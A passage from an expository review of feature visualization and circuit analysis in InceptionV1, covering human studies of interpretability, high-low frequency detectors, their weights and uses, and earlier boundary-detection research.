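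Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 neurons. Nine were chosen because they looked easy to interpret, and the other 36 were picked at random from every branch of every Inception module. The optimised images helped a great deal, but photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, helped more. With photographs, participants answered correctly more often, were more confident, and were about 3.7 seconds faster when they were right. A second experiment with 23 people and 80 neurons had the same outcome, and experts did no better than lay participants.

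This task does not test the causal claim directly, because a participant can succeed by matching images that look alike. The 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues came closer to doing so. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the neuron more. If feature visualizations show what causes a neuron to fire, someone who has seen them should be able to tell which part of the photograph matters.

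The experiment used 18 neurons, one from the 3×3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each of the nine modules. Fifty online participants worked under each of five conditions: optimised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, and no example images. The table compares the main results with those of the other experiments. Guessing would give 50% accuracy throughout.

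| Experiment | Task | No examples | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | choose the more activating photograph | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Same team, second experiment, 1 example | same | – | 64% | 73% |
| Same team, second experiment, 18 examples | same | – | 72% | 91% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | choose the more activating copy of a partly covered photograph | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |
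| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023, nine networks | choose the more activating photograph | – | lower than with photographs | about 80% |

With partly covered photographs, the optimised images and the other kinds of example each raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points over no examples. Two simple rules came close without any examples. One rule assumes that the neuron responds to the main object in the photograph and chooses the copy where less of that object is covered. The other chooses the copy whose square covers the plainer region. Each rule gave 63%. The two lead researchers scored only one to six points higher than the online participants when they took the test, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

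Photographs were just as useful as optimised images, despite their accidental correlations. This counts against the claim that optimised images have a special advantage because they isolate causes. The test was limited, though, because the square always measured 90 by 90 pixels and could not precisely cover a small or oddly shaped feature. Participants also did worse when the two squares had similar effects on the activation, which was the case for some neurons.

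### Results for the early layers

Most of these neurons were in later layers, where features are often parts of objects. Accuracy was fairly even across most of the network, and mixed3a, the earliest layer tested, was slightly harder than most, whether the examples were optimised images or photographs. Stripes and colours are simpler than dog heads, and Borowski and colleagues had expected early neurons to be easier when the examples were optimised images.

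The researchers describe in detail one neuron from the 3×3 branch of mixed3a that appeared to distinguish horizontal stripes from vertical ones. The photographs made this surprisingly clear, while the directions of the lines in the optimised images looked random. Eight of ten participants answered correctly with the photographs and seven of ten with the optimised images. These samples are small, and if ten people guessed, at least seven would be right about 17% of the time. The researchers suspected that the diversity term, and settings not adjusted for each layer, had made the optimised images worse.

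Of the 18 neurons in the 2021 experiment, only neuron 430 in mixed3b, from the pooling branch, gave results clearly below chance. Something led participants to the wrong answer more often than the right one. Zimmermann and colleagues could not identify the neuron's feature in the example images or the test photographs.

The 2023 study covered nine networks, and in most of them the depth of a layer made little difference to how well people did. The exceptions were two networks trained on 400 million images from the web, where later layers were clearly easier than early ones. The study left out the very first convolution layers because people can inspect those filters directly.

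One reason to be careful in applying these scores to early vision is that the experiments ranked whole photographs by a neuron's average activation over all positions. A high-low frequency detector responds within a patch at most 59 pixels wide, so its average over an image depends on how much suitable boundary the image contains. In the 2021 experiment, the covering square hid only about 16% of the image, and an early neuron can be active in many places outside it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* instead used crops around the position where the neuron fired most, which makes the pattern much easier to see. The scores probably understate what a trained researcher can learn about an early neuron from such crops. The experiments also sampled neurons by layer and branch, and none includes a score for the high-low frequency detectors as a family.

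### Less extreme images

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a study whose main part had more than 1,900 online participants and covered 767 neurons. Its main finding was that networks with more parameters or more training data were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine networks. The photographs in the easy version of the task came from the far ends of a neuron's range. To see what happens away from those extremes, they repeated the task with less extreme test photographs and the same example images for two of the other networks, both versions of a design called ResNet-50.

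In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Such a photograph still activates the neuron more than 99% of the others do, but in a collection of 1.2 million, about 12,000 would rank above it. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to chance when they were optimised images. It fell further at the 95th percentile. Neurons that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy.

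One possible explanation is that neurons respond to different things at different levels of activation, so people who study the top examples learn about a special case. The researchers looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations. A neuron that behaved differently at the top might show a separate peak there, but the distribution had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. Another explanation is that people are bad at judging amounts. A photograph with a little fine texture beside a little blur might activate a high-low frequency detector moderately, and a viewer who understood the neuron perfectly could still misjudge how much of the pattern was present. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that success with extreme images is poor evidence that people can predict a neuron's ordinary behaviour.

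### Networks altered to produce false pictures

The experiments so far used networks that nobody had tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that made its visualizations false while the network still classified photographs normally.

Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers trained an extra unit, E, to recognise whether the input is a photograph (E = 1) or an image from the visualization process (E = 0). This is easy because visualization starts from noise and never produces anything resembling a photograph. E then controls which of the other two signals reaches a new unit, A:

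B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large number. Take D = 2, F = 7 and k = 100. For a photograph, B is max(0, 2 − 100) = 0 and C is 7, so A behaves like the feather unit. For a visualization, B is 2 and C is max(0, 7 − 100) = 0, so A behaves like the doughnut unit. Anyone who visualizes A will see doughnuts, although A responds only to feathers in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in the last layer and could make the visualizations show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. E was 99.49% accurate, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

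A second method needed no such detector, because visualizations activate neurons much more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added units that stay inactive at any activation a photograph can produce and dominate above that level. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 neurons nearly the same visualization without changing accuracy.

Both methods require control of the network, and nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with the InceptionV1 that OpenAI studied. The methods matter most to people who have to judge a network that someone else built. They are useful to research on unaltered networks because they prove that visualizations can be completely unrelated to ordinary behaviour. The second method also exploits the same gap in activation that Borowski and colleagues had measured in the unaltered network.

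Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar separation in the ordinary InceptionV1. They used the last layer, where each unit stands for one ImageNet category, so the right answer is known. If the visualization for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they scored how similar the two patterns of activity were. A score of 1 meant the visualization was as similar to photographs of its category as those photographs were to one another, and a score of 0 meant it was no more similar to them than photographs of a different category were.

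The scores were close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, where a cat visualization had no more in common with cat photographs than a pizza photograph did. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The test doesn't establish that conclusion for early vision, because all the visualizations were of units in the last layer. The researchers accepted that a good visualization could differ from photographs in its low-level features. A low score in mixed3a therefore means that a picture made for the "cat" unit contains unusual edges and textures, not that a picture made for a mixed3a neuron misrepresents that neuron. A more relevant check would compare the activity in conv2d2 for a high-low frequency detector's optimised image with the activity for photographs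 that strongly activate the same detector. There are also far fewer layers before mixed3a than before the last layer, so optimised images and photographs have fewer opportunities to take different paths through the network.

### Patterns that appear only in the top examples

Photographs have done better than optimised images in most of these tests, but relying on top examples has its own danger. The clearest demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied Google's language model BERT by finding the sentences that most activated a given neuron.

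The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer had a different theme in each of three text collections. Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, so "responds to song titles" would have been a natural label. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates, and in a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each theme was consistent within its collection and gave no hint of the other two.

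To measure how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or randomly selected. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons), so a clear theme among a neuron's top examples was not evidence that the neuron had a special role.

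Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of possible sentences, and partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The neighbours of a dataset's top-ranked sentence will resemble it and are likely to rank near the top too. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

The effect may be weaker in an image classifier, because an early neuron that sees a patch 59 pixels wide has less room for unrelated themes than a neuron that summarises a whole sentence. Still, the photographs for the high-low frequency detectors all came from ImageNet, which is full of animals and objects in sharp focus against soft backgrounds. The artificial patterns serve as a demanding second dataset because they look nothing like ImageNet photographs, and the interpretation held for both.

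Another remedy is to sample examples from the whole range of activation. If a neuron really detects a property, that property should become steadily more common or more pronounced as activation rises. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a similar test with words, checking whether a word's frequency rose or fell consistently along a neuron's range. It did for 27% of the neuron-word pairs they examined in the collection of novels. Only 7.4% of pairs had a consistent trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, so it is worth using both remedies together.

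Olah and colleagues report that images which moderately activate the curve detectors tend to contain imperfect curves, or curves at slightly the wrong angle. We would expect this of a curve detector, and it would be hard to explain if only the top examples had curves in common. For the high-low frequency detectors, the published photographs all come from the top of the activation range. The tuning curves partly make up for this because they include weak responses as well as strong ones, but only to patterns the researchers made.

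### The case for combining methods

Defenders of feature visualization also use other evidence. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves. The first three use optimised images, dataset examples and artificial curves. For the fourth, they rotated the photographs that activate one detector and checked that the next detector in the family fired instead. The other three concern the neurons' connections. For one of these, they replaced the detectors with hand-written weights that largely reproduce their behaviour.

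The arguments are useful together because they have different weaknesses. Regularisation can distort optimised images but does not affect photographs. Photographs can mislead when they show objects that often occur together, a problem that artificial patterns avoid. For the high-low frequency detectors, the published evidence covers five of the seven arguments, all except rotated photographs and hand-written weights.

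Before any of the experiments above, Olah and colleagues also questioned whether tests on users are the right standard. They argued that such tests measure whether a method is useful to people, not whether researchers' statements about a network are true. A participant who spends a few seconds on eighteen images may fail to identify a neuron that a researcher has labelled correctly after weeks of work with several methods. This is a fair defence of the high-low frequency label, but it is weaker for neurons that the OpenAI group looked at for only a few minutes, because those labels depended much more on the pictures.

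The group also acknowledged that curve detectors may sometimes fire for a different kind of stimulus. Its arguments rule out only that such stimuli are common and have strong effects. The same limit applies to the high-low frequency detectors. There is strong evidence that a change of frequency at the right angle makes them fire, but the evidence that they respond to little else in ordinary photographs is weaker and comes mostly from the diversity term and the highest-ranking crops.

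In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining it with other methods. They caution that even adding photographs may not be enough, since Nanfack and colleagues had shown in 2024 that someone with control of a network can change which photographs most activate its neurons without changing its visualizations. The work on high-low frequency detectors largely fits this advice, because the researchers used optimised images to suggest a label and then tested it with patterns they had designed.

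## How the detectors are built from earlier neurons and used by later ones

Response tests can show that a neuron fires at the patterns its label describes, but they cannot cover every other pattern that might make it fire. The label can also be checked against the neuron's weights. If a neuron detects fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right, earlier neurons that respond to fine texture should excite it from the left side of its receptive field and inhibit it from the right. If its strongest inputs came from feather detectors instead, the label would be wrong, even if it fitted every photograph tested.

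Examining a neuron's weights can correct the impression its feature visualization gives. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) studied a neuron in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet whose visualization looks elaborate. Counting all the layers before it, 12,864 small grids of weights lead to this neuron. The researchers kept 13 of them and set the rest to zero, and the neuron's responses to 2,000 photographs remained highly correlated with the original ones. The most important of the 13 appear to detect a magenta dot at the middle right of the receptive field, which is far simpler than the visualization suggests.

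### Reading weights between hidden layers

Researchers often publish pictures of a network's first-layer weights, because these connect directly to red, green and blue pixel values, but they seldom look at the weights of later layers. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares interpreting those later weights to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where all the numbers are available but someone has to work out what each variable stands for. For example, a weight from conv2d2 neuron 119 to mixed3a neuron 110 means little to someone who does not know what either neuron responds to.

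The researchers place the weights next to a picture of what each neuron responds to. For a 3×3 filter, the connection between two neurons is a grid of nine weights. Since conv2d2 has 192 neurons, each mixed3a detector with 3×3 filters has 192 of these grids, or 1,728 weights, and the researchers usually start with the largest.

Detectors in mixed3a connect to conv2d2 through a bottleneck, so they have no direct weights from it. To get one grid for each conv2d2 neuron, the researchers multiply the weights into the bottleneck by the weights out of it and call the products expanded weights. The result is approximate because it leaves out the ReLU between the two sets of weights.

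### Where the orientation comes from

Each high-low frequency detector responds to a frequency change in one direction, which a network could produce in at least two ways. The detectors in mixed3a might inherit their orientation from neurons in conv2d2 that already respond to a frequency change in a particular direction. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* calls this an equivariant→equivariant circuit, because the earlier and later neurons both come in rotated versions. Alternatively, the earlier neurons might respond to a texture whichever way it is turned, and the direction might come only from where the weights place each texture. This would be an invariant→equivariant circuit.

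The two hypotheses predict different weights. If the detectors inherited their orientation, a detector for a vertical boundary would take input from earlier neurons that respond to vertical boundaries. Its grids would have a stripe of positive weights down the middle, where the boundary runs. A detector for a horizontal boundary would take input from different neurons. If the orientation came from placement, all the detectors would take input from the same neurons, and each grid would be positive on one side and negative on the other. Only the angle of the dividing line would change between detectors.

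The weights fit the placement hypothesis. Most of the strong inputs to mixed3a neuron 110 either excite it from the left and inhibit it from the right, or do the reverse. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the same holds for every other member of the family, with the pattern rotated to a different angle. The researchers were surprised that the same two clusters of conv2d2 neurons supply all the detectors. One cluster responds to generally high-frequency textures and the other to generally low-frequency ones.

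The weights within each column of a grid also roughly follow the proportions 1, 2, 1, as they do in the Sobel filter, a standard hand-built edge detector. The Sobel filter subtracts the brightness on one side of a point from the brightness on the other, giving the middle row double weight. A high-low frequency detector makes a similar subtraction, but between amounts of texture.

One conv2d2 neuron, number 181, does not fit neatly into either cluster. It is an exception to the rule that the inputs have no direction of their own, because it already responds to different textures on the two sides of its receptive field. A detector could inherit an orientation from it, but mixed3a neuron 70 does not appear to do so. Neuron 181 contributes to neuron 70 in the same way as the high-frequency cluster, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall, and the weights between them do not form the positive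 stripe that inheriting its orientation would produce. The researchers suggest that neuron 181 may just respond more strongly to high-frequency patterns.

### The high-frequency and low-frequency factors

Sorting grids by eye into two clusters leaves room for wishful thinking, so the researchers also used a standard mathematical method, non-negative matrix factorization. It approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few simpler patterns. With two patterns, the weight from conv2d2 neuron c to detector k at offset (u, v) becomes

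w_k(c, u, v) ≈ H(c) · S_k(u, v) + L(c) · T_k(u, v)

H(c) and L(c) measure how much neuron c belongs to each of two groups, which are the same for every detector. The grids S_k and T_k describe where detector k uses each group. H and L must be zero or positive, but S and T can take either sign, which is why the method is called one-sided.

This is a large simplification. The published illustration covers six detectors, which together have 10,368 expanded weights from conv2d2. The two-pattern version needs only 492 numbers, 384 for the groups and 108 for the grids.

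Feature visualizations of the two groups showed a generic high-frequency texture for one and a generic low-frequency texture for the other, and the researchers named the groups the HF-factor and the LF-factor. Each factor combines several neurons. The five largest contributions to the HF-factor from conv2d2 are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55, and those to the LF-factor fall only from 0.44 to 0.34. Applying the factorization to the weights from conv2d1, one layer further back, gave a similar pair.

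A visualization might show one particular fine pattern that the group happens to respond to, so the researchers also measured tuning curves for the two factors. They used test images that each contained a single frequency, with wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it, and rotated the pattern through different angles. The responses depended on frequency and hardly at all on angle. On average across angles, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. These results support both the labels and the placement hypothesis, which requires inputs with no strong direction of their own.

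The grids S and T are nearly negatives of each other. Where a detector's weights from the HF-factor are positive, its weights from the LF-factor are negative, and vice versa. If T were exactly −S, the formula would reduce to a single pattern, (H(c) − L(c)) · S_k(u, v). The method returns two factors partly because the researchers did not allow a group to have negative members. That choice is sensible because a neuron's activity after ReLU is never negative, and it makes each factor easy to test separately.

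The bottleneck may also have helped the factors come out so cleanly, because it compresses the channels in a way that resembles the factorization. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but they found similar factors in networks without that bottleneck.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose that the left half of a detector's field contains sharp feathers and the right half a blurred background. The HF-factor has a value of 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, and the LF-factor has a value of 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right. The detector's weights for high frequency are +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and its weights for low frequency are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. With the constant set to zero, the sum is

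(+1)(0.9) + (−1)(0.1) + (−1)(0.2) + (+1)(0.8) = 1.4

ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the detector outputs 1.4. If the scene is mirrored, the four values swap sides and the sum becomes 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −1.4, which ReLU turns into 0. If feathers fill the whole field, the high-frequency terms cancel each other, as do the low-frequency terms, so the output is again 0.

A second detector with all the signs reversed responds to the mirror image and not to the original. The table gives each detector's output and their sum.

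| Image | Detector for fine left | Detector for fine right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, smooth right | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Smooth left, fine right | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Fine texture throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong variation at both frequencies on the left, blank on the right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A later neuron that adds the two outputs gets a signal for a frequency change in either direction. Without the ReLU, the two detectors would give 1.4 and −1.4, and the sum would be 0 for every image.

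The last row shows why a detector benefits from using both factors. Both are 0.9 on the left and 0 on the right, so the image changes in contrast but not in the balance of frequencies. A detector with only the high-frequency weights would output 0.9, but in a detector with both sets, the low-frequency terms cancel this response. Real detectors have less regular weights, so they would cancel it only approximately.

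### How later neurons use the detectors

If high-low frequency detectors help the network find the edges of objects, neurons in the next layer that detect those edges should have strong connections to them. To test this, the researchers ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the total strength of their weights from the whole family, measured by the L2 norm. This is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it counts excitation and inhibition alike. Eight of the top twenty neurons help detect some kind of boundary.

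Eight boundary detectors out of twenty neurons is a large share for one function, though less than half. A random selection of twenty would contain eight on average only if 192 of the layer's 480 neurons were boundary detectors, which seems unlikely given how many other families share the layer. Boundary detection is the main use of these earlier detectors, but they also contribute to neurons for bumps and divots, for line-like and curve-like shapes, and for at least one texture with a different centre and surround.

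Neuron 345 in mixed3b is the clearest example of how a boundary detector combines evidence. It responds to vertical boundaries and receives four kinds of input:

- **Frequency change.** High-low frequency detectors for vertical boundaries excite it along a vertical line. Those with the fine texture on the left and those with it on the right have much the same effect, as in the sum column of the worked example.
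- **Edges.** Edge detectors from earlier in the network supply some of the strongest weights to neurons of this kind. They signal a change in brightness, which often occurs where one object meets another but also occurs within patterns and shadows.
- **Colour change.** Colour-contrast detectors add evidence when the two sides differ in colour, even if they are equally bright.
- **Ends of lines.** Some earlier neurons respond where a line stops. A plausible reason for including them is that an object in front of a striped or textured surface cuts off the lines behind it.

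None of these cues is reliable alone. Olah and colleagues describe the high-low frequency detectors as one of several rules of thumb for finding objects, most useful when the background is out of focus.

Three other object boundary detectors in the layer, neurons 376, 368 and 151, are also insensitive to which side of the boundary has the finer detail. When the researchers grouped the high-low frequency detectors by boundary angle alone, they found that each of these neurons had very similar weights within each group. The high-low frequency detectors distinguish directions over the full 360 degrees, but these later neurons use only the boundary's angle, which spans 180 degrees.

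Inhibition from high-low frequency detectors is also useful because it can signal that a region should be continuous. For example, neuron 314 in mixed3b detects a double boundary. High-low frequency detectors excite it where their angle matches a boundary in its pattern, and inhibit it where they detect a boundary across an object that should continue without interruption.

Later neurons use these detectors in ways that fit the label well, unlike the catalogue's triangle detectors. But connections show only that one neuron can influence another. Changing the connections and observing the effect is a more direct test. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports such an edit in a later part of the network, where removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports no comparable edit.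 One could remove the fifteen neurons and check whether mixed3b neuron 345 stops responding to focused objects on blurred backgrounds while still responding to boundaries between colours.

### Detecting the absence of colour

Adding the outputs of two opposite detectors works like the logical operation OR, since the sum is positive if either of them fires. The black-and-white detectors in mixed3a, with their mostly negative weights from colour neurons, add a NOT. Roughly, each of them computes

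NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR colour 3 …)

Negative weights alone could never make a neuron fire, because the sum of its inputs would be zero or less. It also needs a positive constant or some excitation from elsewhere. As an invented example, take a constant of 1 and a weight of −1 from each of three colour neurons:

output = max(0, 1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃)

On a grey patch, all three colour neurons are at 0 and the output is 1. If any one of them reaches 1, the output is 0, and further colours make no difference. The neuron can also give intermediate values, unlike a true logical operation. A faint colour with c₁ = 0.3 and the other two at 0 gives 0.7, so the label "detects the absence of colour" is accurate only as a matter of degree.

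Many members of this family compare one side of their receptive field with the other, and their circuit closely resembles that of the high-low frequency detectors. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* describes two groups of earlier neurons that are mostly insensitive to direction, one for colour in general and one for black and white. The weights place one group on each side, at an angle that varies from detector to detector. *Visualizing Weights* uses the two families as its main examples of how a few factors can explain the weights of a whole set of neurons.

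The next layer uses the oriented detectors to build neurons with no orientation. Neuron 208 in mixed3b responds to a black-and-white centre, and its strongest inputs from mixed3a are five detectors of black and white versus colour. Their combined effect is hard to see from the individual connections, but the expanded weights from conv2d2, one layer further back, show that colour in the centre inhibits the neuron.

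### Rebuilding a circuit by hand

The most demanding test of a description derived from a detector's weights is to use it to write weights for a new detector and see whether the two behave similarly. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, did this for the curve detectors in mixed3b.

Unlike high-low frequency detectors, curve detectors inherit their orientation from their inputs, which are mainly line detectors and smaller, cruder curve detectors. The weights from an early curve detector to a full one with the same orientation form a 5×5 grid in which the positive cells trace a curve. At each point along that curve, the full detector responds to a short piece of curve that runs in the right direction, and early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Over successive layers, Gabor filters combine into rough lines, then into clean lines and early curves, and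 then into the final curve detectors. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that a vision transformer, a very different type of network, also builds curve detectors from line detectors.

The researchers wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to this plan. The result had hundreds of neurons across five layers and about 50,000 weights, none of them copied from InceptionV1. The task was manageable because most neurons were rotated copies of a few templates, which reduced the work about fiftyfold.

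Cammarata and colleagues gave both networks the same artificial curves, varying the radius and orientation. The hand-written detectors approximated the responses of the natural ones across the range but, unlike them, are not robust to different colours and textures. The plan therefore captures how the network detects the shape of a curve, but not everything that lets it find curves in photographs.

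In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) discusses the experiment from the perspective of the philosophy of science. Biologists often explain a mechanism by dividing it into parts and finding out what each part does, and sometimes they then recombine the parts in a model. Rabiza regards the hand-written network as an example of this recombination and takes its success as evidence that the researchers divided the original circuit correctly.

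The successful reconstruction shows that the described parts are enough to produce the behaviour, at least for plain curves. But different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and an engineer could write a curve detector without having seen InceptionV1. The reason to think that InceptionV1 uses this method is that the researchers found the same pattern in its weights. The evidence from the weights and the reconstruction are each much less convincing alone.

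For the high-low frequency detectors, only a reading of the weights has been published, although Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the test with hand-written weights could be adapted to this family. The last stage would be simple to write because it consists of two factors and one small pattern at fifteen angles. The conv2d2 neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture at any angle would be harder, since *High-Low Frequency Detectors* traces the two factors back only to conv2d1. If the hand-written detectors had the same tuning curves as the natural ones, the weights outside the two factors would matter little for that tuning.

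### What the analysis of weights leaves out

Expanded weights ignore the ReLU in the bottleneck, so they can be wrong even in a small circuit. Suppose neuron A excites a bottleneck channel with a weight of +1, neuron B inhibits it with a weight of −1, and the channel excites a detector with a weight of +1. If A is 1 and B is 3, the channel's sum is −2, ReLU turns it into 0, and the detector receives nothing. The expanded weights, +1 for A and −1 for B, predict an inhibition of 2. The approximation is exact only when the channel's sum is positive.

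The error becomes serious for the boundary detectors. Neuron 89 in conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed mixed3b neuron 345. It excites some of them and inhibits their opposites at the same position, and neuron 345 adds both kinds. In the expanded weights from neuron 89 to neuron 345, these effects cancel, as they did in the worked example without ReLU. A researcher who looked only at those weights would conclude that fine texture has almost no effect on the boundary detector. *Visualizing Weights* warns of this and suggests remedies, such as calculating the largest effect one neuron can have on the other, or measuring the effect for particular images.

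Factorization has a similar weakness for these neurons. When applied to a boundary detector, the basic form of the method puts detectors for opposite directions into the same component because their weights are so alike, which makes the component hard to interpret. The method worked well for the high-low frequency detectors because their inputs happen to divide into two groups with opposite effects.

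Templates can also hide irregularities. If one neuron in a family has slightly different connections, someone who studies a single member and assumes the rest are rotated copies would miss it.

The largest gap in this account is the small weights. Every detector has a few strong inputs that make sense and a great many weak ones that nobody has examined. Olah and colleagues say they could not explain the smaller weights of the curve detectors. Weak connections may still matter, since a hundred weights of 0.02 that act in the same direction can have as much effect as a single weight of 2. *Visualizing Weights* leaves open how much of the network's behaviour depends on them.

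Hamblin and colleagues estimate how much a target neuron's response would change without each connection by multiplying the signal the connection carries by the response's sensitivity to that signal. They keep the connections with the highest scores, set the others to zero without retraining, and check how well the neuron's responses to 2,000 photographs correlate with the original ones. They tested 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including an Inception model. Scores of this type identified the important connections better than the size of the weights did. This is a reason for caution about the habit of looking at the largest weights first, since a large weight has little effect if the neuron it comes from rarely fires.

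Neurons differed greatly in how many connections they needed. In a version of AlexNet trained to rely on fewer connections, all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 after losing half their connections. Some still did well with one connection in a thousand, while others deteriorated after losing far fewer. The study gives no separate figure for high-low frequency detectors, so no one has yet measured how much of their response to photographs the two factors account for.

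## Whether anyone had described these features before

The OpenAI researchers wrote in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that they would not have expected such a feature before they looked. The ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, goes further in its summary of the paper and calls the family "previously undocumented".

The best support for that stronger claim comes from the recognition systems that preceded convolutional networks. Neither SIFT nor HOG had a unit that detected changes in spatial frequency, so an engineer who knew only these systems would have had no name for a high-low frequency detector.

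"Unexpected" can mean that recognition programs did not use a feature, that nobody in vision research had described it, or that the people who examined the network did not predict it. SIFT and HOG are evidence only about the first meaning. Recognition was only one branch of vision research, and other researchers studied how to find the boundaries in a photograph or how people tell one texture from another. In a paper on texture discrimination, Liu and Wang (2002) cite studies of human texture perception from as early as 1962.

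### Comparing the two halves of a disc

In *Learning to detect natural image boundaries* (2004), Martin, Fowlkes and Malik distinguished the boundaries of objects from edges, which are abrupt changes in something like brightness or colour. The OpenAI group later made a similar distinction. The Canny detector, a standard method of the time, looks for steps in brightness, so it responds throughout textured regions, which contain many small edges but no boundary, and misses boundaries between textures that are about equally bright.

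The program that Martin and colleagues wrote places a disc on each pixel and cuts it in half along a diameter. It builds a histogram of some property for each half and calculates how much the two histograms differ:

χ²(g, h) = ½ Σ_i (g_i − h_i)² / (g_i + h_i)

Here g_i and h_i are the shares of each half that fall into bin i. The result is 0 if the two histograms are identical and 1 if they have no bins in common. The program repeats the calculation for eight orientations of the diameter and three sizes of disc.

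It makes this comparison separately for brightness, colour and texture. For texture, it first applies 13 small filters at every pixel: six pairs of oriented filters, and one that responds to a spot unlike its surroundings. It then groups pixels with similar responses. Each group is a "texton", a basic element of texture such as a bar or a corner, and the histogram counts the textons in each half of the disc.

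Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sharp feather fills the left half and a blurred background fills the right. On the left, 80% of the pixels belong to a fine-texture texton and 20% to a flat one. On the right, the shares are 10% and 90%. The texture difference is ½ (0.7²/0.9 + 0.7²/1.1), or about 0.49, which is strong evidence of a boundary even if both sides have the same brightness and colour.

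Martin and colleagues trained a classifier to combine the measurements, using 200 photographs that people had divided by hand into "things" or parts of things, and tested it on another 100. They scored it with F = 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of its detections that match a line someone drew, and recall (R) is the share of the human lines that it finds.

| Detector | F |
|---|---|
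| Canny | 0.58 |
| Colour difference alone | 0.60 |
| Brightness difference alone | 0.62 |
| Texture difference alone, all three disc sizes | 0.63 |
| Brightness and texture | 0.65 |
| Brightness, colour and texture | 0.67 |
| Median person, compared with other people | 0.80 |

Texture was at least as informative as brightness, and Martin and colleagues concluded that finding boundaries in natural images requires treating texture explicitly. They also found that a linear model, which adds the cues with fixed weights, combined them well enough.

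This is a close precedent for the boundary detectors in mixed3b. Neuron 345 also adds up weighted evidence from edges, colour contrast and changes in texture. Its fourth cue, the ends of lines, has no counterpart in the 2004 program. Like the neuron, the program ignores the direction of the change, because χ² squares each difference and so stays the same when the two halves of the disc are swapped.

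The high-low frequency detectors match less closely, because each responds only when the fine texture is on a particular side. The texture difference is also less specific, since it would be just as large where horizontal stripes meet vertical stripes of the same width, with no change in frequency. The closest equivalents among InceptionV1's early neurons are the handful in conv2d2 that respond to different textures on their two sides.

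The idea of comparing two halves also predates 2004. Martin and colleagues credit Ruzon and Tomasi with a "compass operator" that compared colour histograms to find edges and corners, and Rubner and Tomasi with similar work on oriented texture. None of this work was part of a recognition system, and Martin and colleagues deliberately took no position on how an object recognition program might use the boundaries they detected.

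### The filter-rectify-filter model

Models of human texture perception come closer to the high-low frequency detectors. Vision scientists call a border first-order when a difference in brightness defines it. A second-order border separates regions that can have the same average brightness but differ in some other way. *Surround suppression supports second-order feature encoding by macaque V1 and V2 neurons* (Hallum and Movshon, 2014) gives the example of a border between textures with the same orientation but different spatial frequencies. High-low frequency detectors respond to this kind of border, and the paper cites reviews of such work from as early as 1998.

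A single linear filter cannot reliably find a second-order border. Suppose small filters respond to fine stripes on the left of a border with 1, −1, 1, −1, and to a smooth area on the right with 0, 0, 0, 0. A wide filter that adds the left responses and subtracts the right ones gives 0, because the positive and negative responses on the left cancel. If negative responses are set to zero first, the left responses become 1, 0, 1, 0 and the wide filter gives 2.

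Those three operations are the filter-rectify-filter model. Small filters respond to fine patterns, rectification prevents their outputs from cancelling, and a larger filter compares the results across a region. With the half-wave form of rectification, which sets negative values to zero just as ReLU does, the output at position x is

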